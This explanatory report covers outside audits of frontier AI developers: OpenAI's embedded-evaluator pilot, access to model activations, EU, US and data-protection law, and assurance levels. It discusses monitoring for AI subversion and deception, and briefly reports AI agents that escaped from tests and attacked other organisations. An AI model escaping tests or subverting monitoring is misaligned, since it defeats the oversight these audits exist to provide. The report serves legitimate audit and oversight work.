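Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would welcome outside evaluators with employee-level access to assess risks from AI. Neither this article nor NPR's describes Anthropic's terms on activations, user data or redaction.

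"Employee-level" is a vague standard for all three. If a company lets only a few employees open customers' conversations, an embedded evaluator could have the same access as most of the staff without being able to open any. Similarly, access to activations could depend on whether the company treats the evaluator like an interpretability researcher or like someone in another department.

Outsiders have already examined Anthropic's work in other ways. NPR links to a November 2026 METR report on the company's use of AI to speed up model development, which raised concern about how close companies are to automating that work. For research on real conversations, Anthropic has used a much more restricted arrangement, the pilot in which it ran outsiders' studies itself. This protects users better than employee-level access would, but gives the company more control over what outsiders learn.

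### The dispute over employee-like access

On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, published a letter on how embedding should work. Its dozens of signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International, they asked for the following:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors
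- access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators with different specialities at each company

The Transluce agreement partly meets the second condition, through the board committee. It doesn't meet the first, because Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal models conflicts with the third.

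Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, which makes it hard for an employee to raise a concern privately. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

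Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, so he may bear a grudge, but he also knew more than most critics about how the company works with evaluators. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge.

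In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision during the talks. Nightingale wrote in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced, and too little to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine.

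Chen's word "initial" could explain part of the disagreement, because the November announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages. But if Meinke has described the offer correctly, it is narrower than even the first stage, which was to cover several models, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. Seeing one part of one model's training might show Apollo whether the training rewarded subversion, but it would not answer Apollo's other questions: whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

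Apollo had less reason to be surprised by the general limits. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo could complain without breaking its agreement because OpenAI had accepted that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions of its work.

### What GovAI and RUSI recommend

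GovAI poses seven design questions for any embedded assessment. OpenAI's pilot answers them as follows:

| Design question | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|
| Scope | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring, mainly in training and internal use |
| Information gathering | Selected models and records; approved employees for Apollo; no Slack |
| Duration | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Timing | Includes models that OpenAI has not released |
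| Terms of engagement | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff; Transluce takes no payment |
| Disclosure | Public reports, subject to redaction |
| Escalation | For Transluce, a contact, then executives and a board committee |

GovAI recommends that developers start assessments now and cover at least three areas: monitoring of the AI agents they use internally, those agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. It wants assessments to run continuously, with detailed reports at least every quarter. The pilot covers alignment and monitoring, but none of the four assessors focuses mainly on agents' permissions. Apollo's two reports in four months would meet the quarterly minimum, but only until the pilot ends. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

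RUSI's report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, starts from the developer's security. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. It identifies seven risks of outside access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with it
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
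- access that continues after the work ends

The report's matrix rates how severe each risk is for six kinds of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure. It then matches the risks with technical, procedural and contractual measures, and assigns each measure to the developer, the evaluator or both. It also recommends common terms and access tiers, shared standards for secure access, and regular revision as threats change.

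Some of these risks are easier to manage on site. A developer can close an auditor's account on the last day of the audit, and a stolen password is less useful if it works only on a machine inside the building. But the list concentrates on harm to the model and the company. An authorised auditor could deliberately read a user's medical history, and none of the seven headings covers this risk well, so an audit of real conversations needs an eighth heading for it.

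GovAI's "employee-like" access seems to conflict with RUSI's principle of least privilege, giving people only the access their task requires. In their letter, the evaluators ask for the access of an internal assessor rather than that of any employee, which suggests a compromise. If the developer's own team studying deception can read activations from test prompts but can't open customers' conversations, an outside team could work under the same rule.

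### Secrets and reputations

Suppose an assessor finds that a company's deception tests missed half of the lies planted in a model. This finding contains no user text, weights or architectural details, so a contract that lets the company suppress it permanently is protecting the company's reputation. A short delay is easier to defend, because it gives the company time to fix the weakness before someone exploits it.

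| Term | What it protects | How it could weaken the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Work only on the developer's devices | Users and secrets, against copying | The developer may see the auditor's methods |
| Vetting of staff | Users and secrets, against untrustworthy auditors | The developer could reject critics |
| Removal of confidential details | Trade secrets, and users if the details are personal | Readers can't check the evidence |
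| Time to fix problems first | Users, if outsiders could exploit the flaw | A long delay could hide a problem until it no longer matters |
| Ban on results about internal models | Product plans and capabilities | The public may not learn of a danger |
| Advance approval of employee contacts | Secrets outside the auditor's task | Employees can't raise concerns privately |
| Power to remove unfavourable findings | Reputation only | Readers can't trust a good result |

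Apollo's agreement rules out the last term. The ban on results about internal models is harder to judge, because OpenAI has a legitimate reason to hide an unannounced product, but the ban also covers results that would reveal nothing about it, such as a general flaw in the company's tests. The ban is a serious restriction because embedding auditors is supposed to catch dangers that arise before release. A contract could lift the ban once the model is released, or allow earlier publication if the report leaves out the model's identity and capabilities.

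An assessor's right to describe refused requests and removed evidence reveals none of the developer's technical secrets. It lets readers tell whether the assessor looked for a problem and found none or was never able to look. This right is especially important in a pilot where the developer decides on nearly every request.

### Terms for the example audit

The example audit already needs someone to read about 400 conversations on the developer's systems. Each has about 700 words, so reading them all at 250 words a minute takes nearly 20 hours, plus time to check facts. An embedded auditor could finish within a few weeks.

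The auditor doesn't need free access to the other 9,600 conversations or their activations, because the noisy counts are enough for those. The auditor can still explore the model freely on its own prompts. This keeps the main advantage of working on site without giving the auditor every user's conversation.

The contract should forbid auditors from trying to identify users, copying conversations into notes, or using anything they learn about a user for another purpose. These duties need to continue after the auditor leaves. Software can enforce the limit of 400 conversations and record who opened each one, so that if part of a conversation later appears in public, the developer can find out who had opened it. But software can't stop someone from remembering a name, so it is still worth removing names and other identifying details before auditors read the conversations, even when every auditor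 has passed a security check.

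## What the law requires and permits

An audit contract can decide who sees what only within legal limits. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand deep access to a model, and the accompanying code of practice explicitly mentions activations, but neither gives a private auditor a right to them. California's and New York's laws on advanced models don't require outside access. Data-protection law matters more for users. In Europe, activations from users' conversations will usually count as personal data for the developer, and often for the auditor too.

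### Activations in the EU code of practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models on the EU market. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code that sets out one way to meet those duties. Companies that don't sign it have to show that they meet the duties another way.

Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits developers to giving evaluation teams "adequate" access to the model. This includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Developers must also consider how deeper access could endanger the model's security, and take suitable precautions.

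Appendix 3.5 extends the same standard to outsiders. A signatory must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or the signatory searches early, such as through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. The evaluators need relevant expertise, their own security procedures and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The signatory can run background checks on anyone who might access unreleased weights, but it can't store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission.

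The code therefore treats the developer's staff and outsiders alike on activations, but "as appropriate" leaves the developer a lot of room to refuse. Charnock and colleagues point out that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they put full access to activations in the last group. On their reading, a developer could withhold activations and still follow the code. They add that such access may suit models with a large jump in capabilities, or audits that privacy-preserving tools can support. As enclaves and restricted interfaces improve, developers will find it harder to argue that activations are too risky to share.

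Outsiders are entitled to less once a model is on the market. Measure 3.5, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, but it doesn't mention activations. The developer can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. One rule requires evaluators who come across confidential user data to collect no more than necessary, keep it private and delete it as soon as the law allows.

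The code might not apply to the example audit at all. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each training token. If the example model has 70 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3, the total is

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

which is below the threshold. The audit's subject is a poor fit too. The code names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot that wrongly tells someone not to worry about a swollen lymph node doesn't clearly fall under any of them, although frequent deception could be evidence of a loss of control.

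### The Commission's own access

The European Commission has much stronger powers than a private auditor. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, its AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the documents it has requested don't show this, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

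Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), such a request can cover the weights, the machines that run the model and anything that the developer's employees can access. It can also include access to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model is running, which must cover reading activations and steering, although the regulation uses neither term. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests, which protects test questions better than many private contracts do.

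Access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify the technical means and conditions in each decision. The regulation doesn't require an enclave or a cap on output, so a developer that wants them would have to persuade the Commission to include them.

Confidentiality rests mainly on legal duties. Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, ask only for data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. Outside experts take on the same duties. Before appointing them, the Commission checks their security procedures and any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

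The Commission has made only limited use of these powers. They took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" in this case, so it had not yet demanded access to either company's models.

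The case could also decide how much the Act helps auditors of unreleased models. The Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it therefore excludes models that escape from a testing environment. If it does, outside access to unreleased models will depend on voluntary agreements like those at OpenAI.

Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. With so few staff, the Commission will probably need outside experts for any audit that involves activations.

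### California, New York and the federal government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must report how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require any involvement. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

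SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Auditors could follow the same rule in their own reports.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Amendments made it similar to California's law. The act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't require them to hire an auditor or give anyone access to model activations.

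No US federal statute requires a developer to give a private auditor access either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under formally voluntary agreements. Those agreements cover the government's own testers, so an independent auditor in the United States still has to negotiate its own access.

### Are activations personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, and they argue that an activation is the user's text in another form. By that argument, a company that stores or sends activations is handling the text itself, and one that deletes a prompt but keeps its activations hasn't deleted the text.

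The Hamburg data-protection authority's view that a language model's weights are not personal data is compatible with the finding that prompts can be recovered from activations. Hamburg was considering whether anyone could extract training data from weights, which is usually much harder than recovering a prompt from its activations.

The argument is convincing about the text, but it omits that recovered text is personal data only if it relates to an identifiable person. An auditor who recovers "What is the capital of Peru?" with no account name attached learns nothing about who asked. If the auditor recovers a message in which the only vet in a named village describes her cancer treatment, it can identify her.

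In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much depends on the recipient. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent more than a thousand of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the Board could match the codes to people. The EU's data-protection supervisor objected that the Board had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments.

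The Court made three points that bear on audits:

- A person's opinion relates to that person by its nature, so the supervisor didn't have to analyse each comment to show this.
- Coded data can be personal for the sender but not for the recipient. It depends on whether the recipient has means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use, including by combining the data with other information.
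- The sender's duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the sender can identify, at the time it collects the data. The Board therefore had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte couldn't identify anyone.

In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about IP addresses, the Court explained that a method of identifying someone is not "reasonably likely" to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

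### An auditor with and without the weights

For the developer, activations from a user's conversation are almost certainly personal data if it can link them to the user's account. Removing the account name before sending them to the auditor doesn't change this, because the developer still has the link. The auditor's position depends on what it receives and what else it has:

| What the auditor has | What it could recover | Probable status in the auditor's hands |
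|---|---|---|
| Activations at every token, and the weights | Nearly all the text | The same as the text |
| Activations at every token, and a way to collect more from its own prompts | Much of the text | Usually the same as the text |
| Averaged activations, without the weights | The topic and some traits | Uncertain |
| One score per conversation, with a code | Whatever trait the probe detects | Personal if the auditor can link the code to someone |
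| Noisy counts over 10,000 conversations | Almost nothing about any one person | Not personal |

An auditor with the weights would find it hard to argue that recovery takes disproportionate effort. At the speeds Thomas and colleagues measured, recovering one long conversation would take hours at most, and the auditor wouldn't need to recover all 10,000 to identify someone. The same applies to any auditor of an open model such as Llama 3.

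Withholding the weights offers limited protection, because an auditor who can collect activations from its own prompts could still train an inverter. The case for treating activations as anonymous is therefore strongest when the auditor receives only averages, has no way to build an inverter and has promised not to try. Even then, the developer would be taking a legal risk, because nobody has tested how much text the averages reveal.

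A contractual promise not to identify anyone is useful but probably not enough alone. *Breyer* was about methods of identifying people that the law prohibits, and a contract is a weaker barrier than a law. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court also required the protective measures to work in practice. The safest course is to redact conversations before the model reads them, because then even a perfect reconstruction of the text might not identify anyone.

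Since 2025, California's privacy law has specified that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed or encrypted files and AI systems that can output personal information. Activations would easily fit this category, though the law doesn't list them.

### Proposed changes to the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of a package of amendments described in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The proposal would have written into the definition of personal data that information isn't personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify anyone from it, even if another organisation can.

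White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU governments agreed to keep the existing wording of the definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes or other substitutes. The Council of the EU announced this position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing definition and the Court's reading of it continue to apply.

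The Commission's wording would have made little difference to an auditor with the weights, because such an auditor has the means to recover the text whichever wording applies. It would mainly have reassured auditors who receive averages or coded scores.

### Permission, purpose and deletion

A developer that shares personal data with an auditor needs a legal basis. The most likely one is "legitimate interests", which applies if the developer or someone else has a genuine interest, the data is needed to pursue it, and users' interests and rights don't outweigh it. Finding out whether a chatbot lies to people is a strong interest. The example request also meets the necessity test better than most, because it releases only counts and lets the auditor read about 400 conversations instead of 10,000.

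The GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, sexuality and several other subjects unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests isn't one. The developer could ask for users' explicit consent, or use an exception for scientific research where EU or national law provides one. Otherwise it may have to leave out conversations about these subjects, and then the audit couldn't measure how often the model lies about illness. The prohibition applies even if the developer runs the probe itself and sends the auditor only a count.

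Users' data must also be used only for the purpose the developer collected it for, or a compatible one. A deception audit is fairly close to the original purpose of providing a reliable chatbot, but training an inverter on the same activations, or using them to find out which users are pregnant, is not. Requiring a new request for each new probe helps legally as well as technically, because someone has to check the purpose each time.

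An independent auditor probably has heavier duties under the GDPR than one that only follows the developer's instructions. The GDPR calls an organisation that handles personal data on someone else's instructions a processor, and one that decides why and how to use the data a controller. An auditor that chooses what to investigate is probably a controller and has to justify its own use of the data.

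Developers should also name auditors among the possible recipients in their privacy notices. After *EDPS v SRB*, they can't skip this by arguing that the activations will be anonymous to the auditor. If the notice didn't mention auditors when the 10,000 conversations took place, the developer should sample newer conversations instead.

Activations, key-value caches and individual scores should have the same deletion date as the conversations they come from. If a user successfully asks the developer to erase a conversation, the developer must normally tell everyone who received it to erase it too. This is much easier if everything except the noisy counts stays on the developer's machines. The auditor can keep the counts, its code and the enclave's attestation reports as evidence. A published hash of the conversations can also stay public if the developer added a secret random number to them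 before hashing. Without that number, someone could use the hash to confirm a guess about what a user wrote.

### Promises to business customers

A business customer that uses a model through an API usually has a contract limiting what the developer can do with its data. Often the developer is only a processor, handling the data of the customer's users on the customer's behalf. Under the GDPR, it then needs the customer's written authorisation to bring in an auditor as a further processor, and the customer's instruction to hand the data to an independent controller. Some customers also pay for the developer not to keep conversations, so auditors can't examine them later.

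The simplest option is to exclude business customers, as Anthropic did in its pilot with outside researchers. But then a finding that the model lies in fewer than 2% of its responses would apply only to consumers. A developer could invite business customers to join, though those that agree may not be typical. It could also give each customer the probe and ask for a noisy count in return, so that no one has to share conversations. Customers using open models could run the probe themselves, but for closed models the developer would still have to compute the scores during the conversations.

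### What trade-secret law expects

Weights, architecture and training methods can be trade secrets under both the US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive. Both laws require that the information have value because it is secret and that its owner take reasonable steps to keep it secret. An owner can show it to an auditor who has a duty of confidentiality without losing protection, but disclosing it to someone without that duty can end the protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that an owner who makes such an unprotected disclosure loses the property right in the secret.

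How much care is reasonable depends on the circumstances, so a court would probably expect more for the weights than for a description of the training data. A signed agreement is the minimum. It should identify the secret material, limit access to named people and specify when they must return or delete the material. Access logs and output caps would also help the developer show that it took care to protect the secret.

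The contract needs to restrict what the auditor calculates as well as what it copies. Both laws generally let people work out a secret by studying something they obtained lawfully, although the EU directive excludes anyone with a valid duty not to. An auditor who received the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix might therefore argue that solving for the matrix was legal. The developer can prevent this by banning attempts to reconstruct weights, architecture or users' text, as long as it expressly permits the analysis the audit needs. A contract cannot make a widely known fact secret again, so a model's width may not qualify for protection if it can be worked out from public outputs for a few dollars.

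An auditor's test questions and probes may be trade secrets too, so the auditor should get the developer's promise of confidentiality before bringing them on site.

Confidentiality also has legal exceptions. US law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The protection covers contractors and consultants, and a company whose contract doesn't tell them about it can't claim extra damages or legal fees from them. The EU directive is broader and protects people who reveal misconduct to serve the public interest. A model could be dangerous without anyone having broken the law, so an auditor should also ask for a contractual right to warn a regulator.

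### Grading an audit by its depth

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor could check. Several schemes grade this, but they measure different things:

| Scheme | What it grades | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, for security products | How thoroughly an evaluator examines the product | Tests against a description of what the product does | A formally verified design |
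| Charnock and colleagues' access levels | What the developer provides | Outputs and minimal information | Activations, gradients and comprehensive information |
| Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels | How much confidence the conclusions deserve | The best of current practice | Confidence that the company hasn't deceived the auditor in any important way |

A fourth scheme, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions instead of levels. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires evaluators to have enough technical access to assess the particular characteristic they are testing. This requirement suits a narrow audit, but readers can't tell from it how far to trust the result.

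Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI generally. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at risks across the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, extend these requirements further, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out significant deception.

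The example audit belongs at AAL-1, even though it uses activations that Charnock and colleagues place at their highest access level. The auditor examines only one model and one behaviour, and trusts the developer to supply the right model version, a fair sample of conversations and honest scores. Sending the auditor more activations wouldn't fix either limitation.

If auditors checked the developer's inputs through a committed log, an independently attested enclave and spot checks on the scores, the result would depend much less on the developer's word, as AAL-2 requires. But an audit at that level would also have to cover matters such as the developer's security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, so the deception test could only be one part of it.

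Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. In the example audit, the 2% claim would lapse when the developer changes the model or its system prompt. If that happens every few weeks, a one-off audit could be out of date before the auditor publishes it, and the developer would need to rerun the registered probe on each new version. The auditor would also have to use fresh prompts of its own to check that the probe still works on that version.
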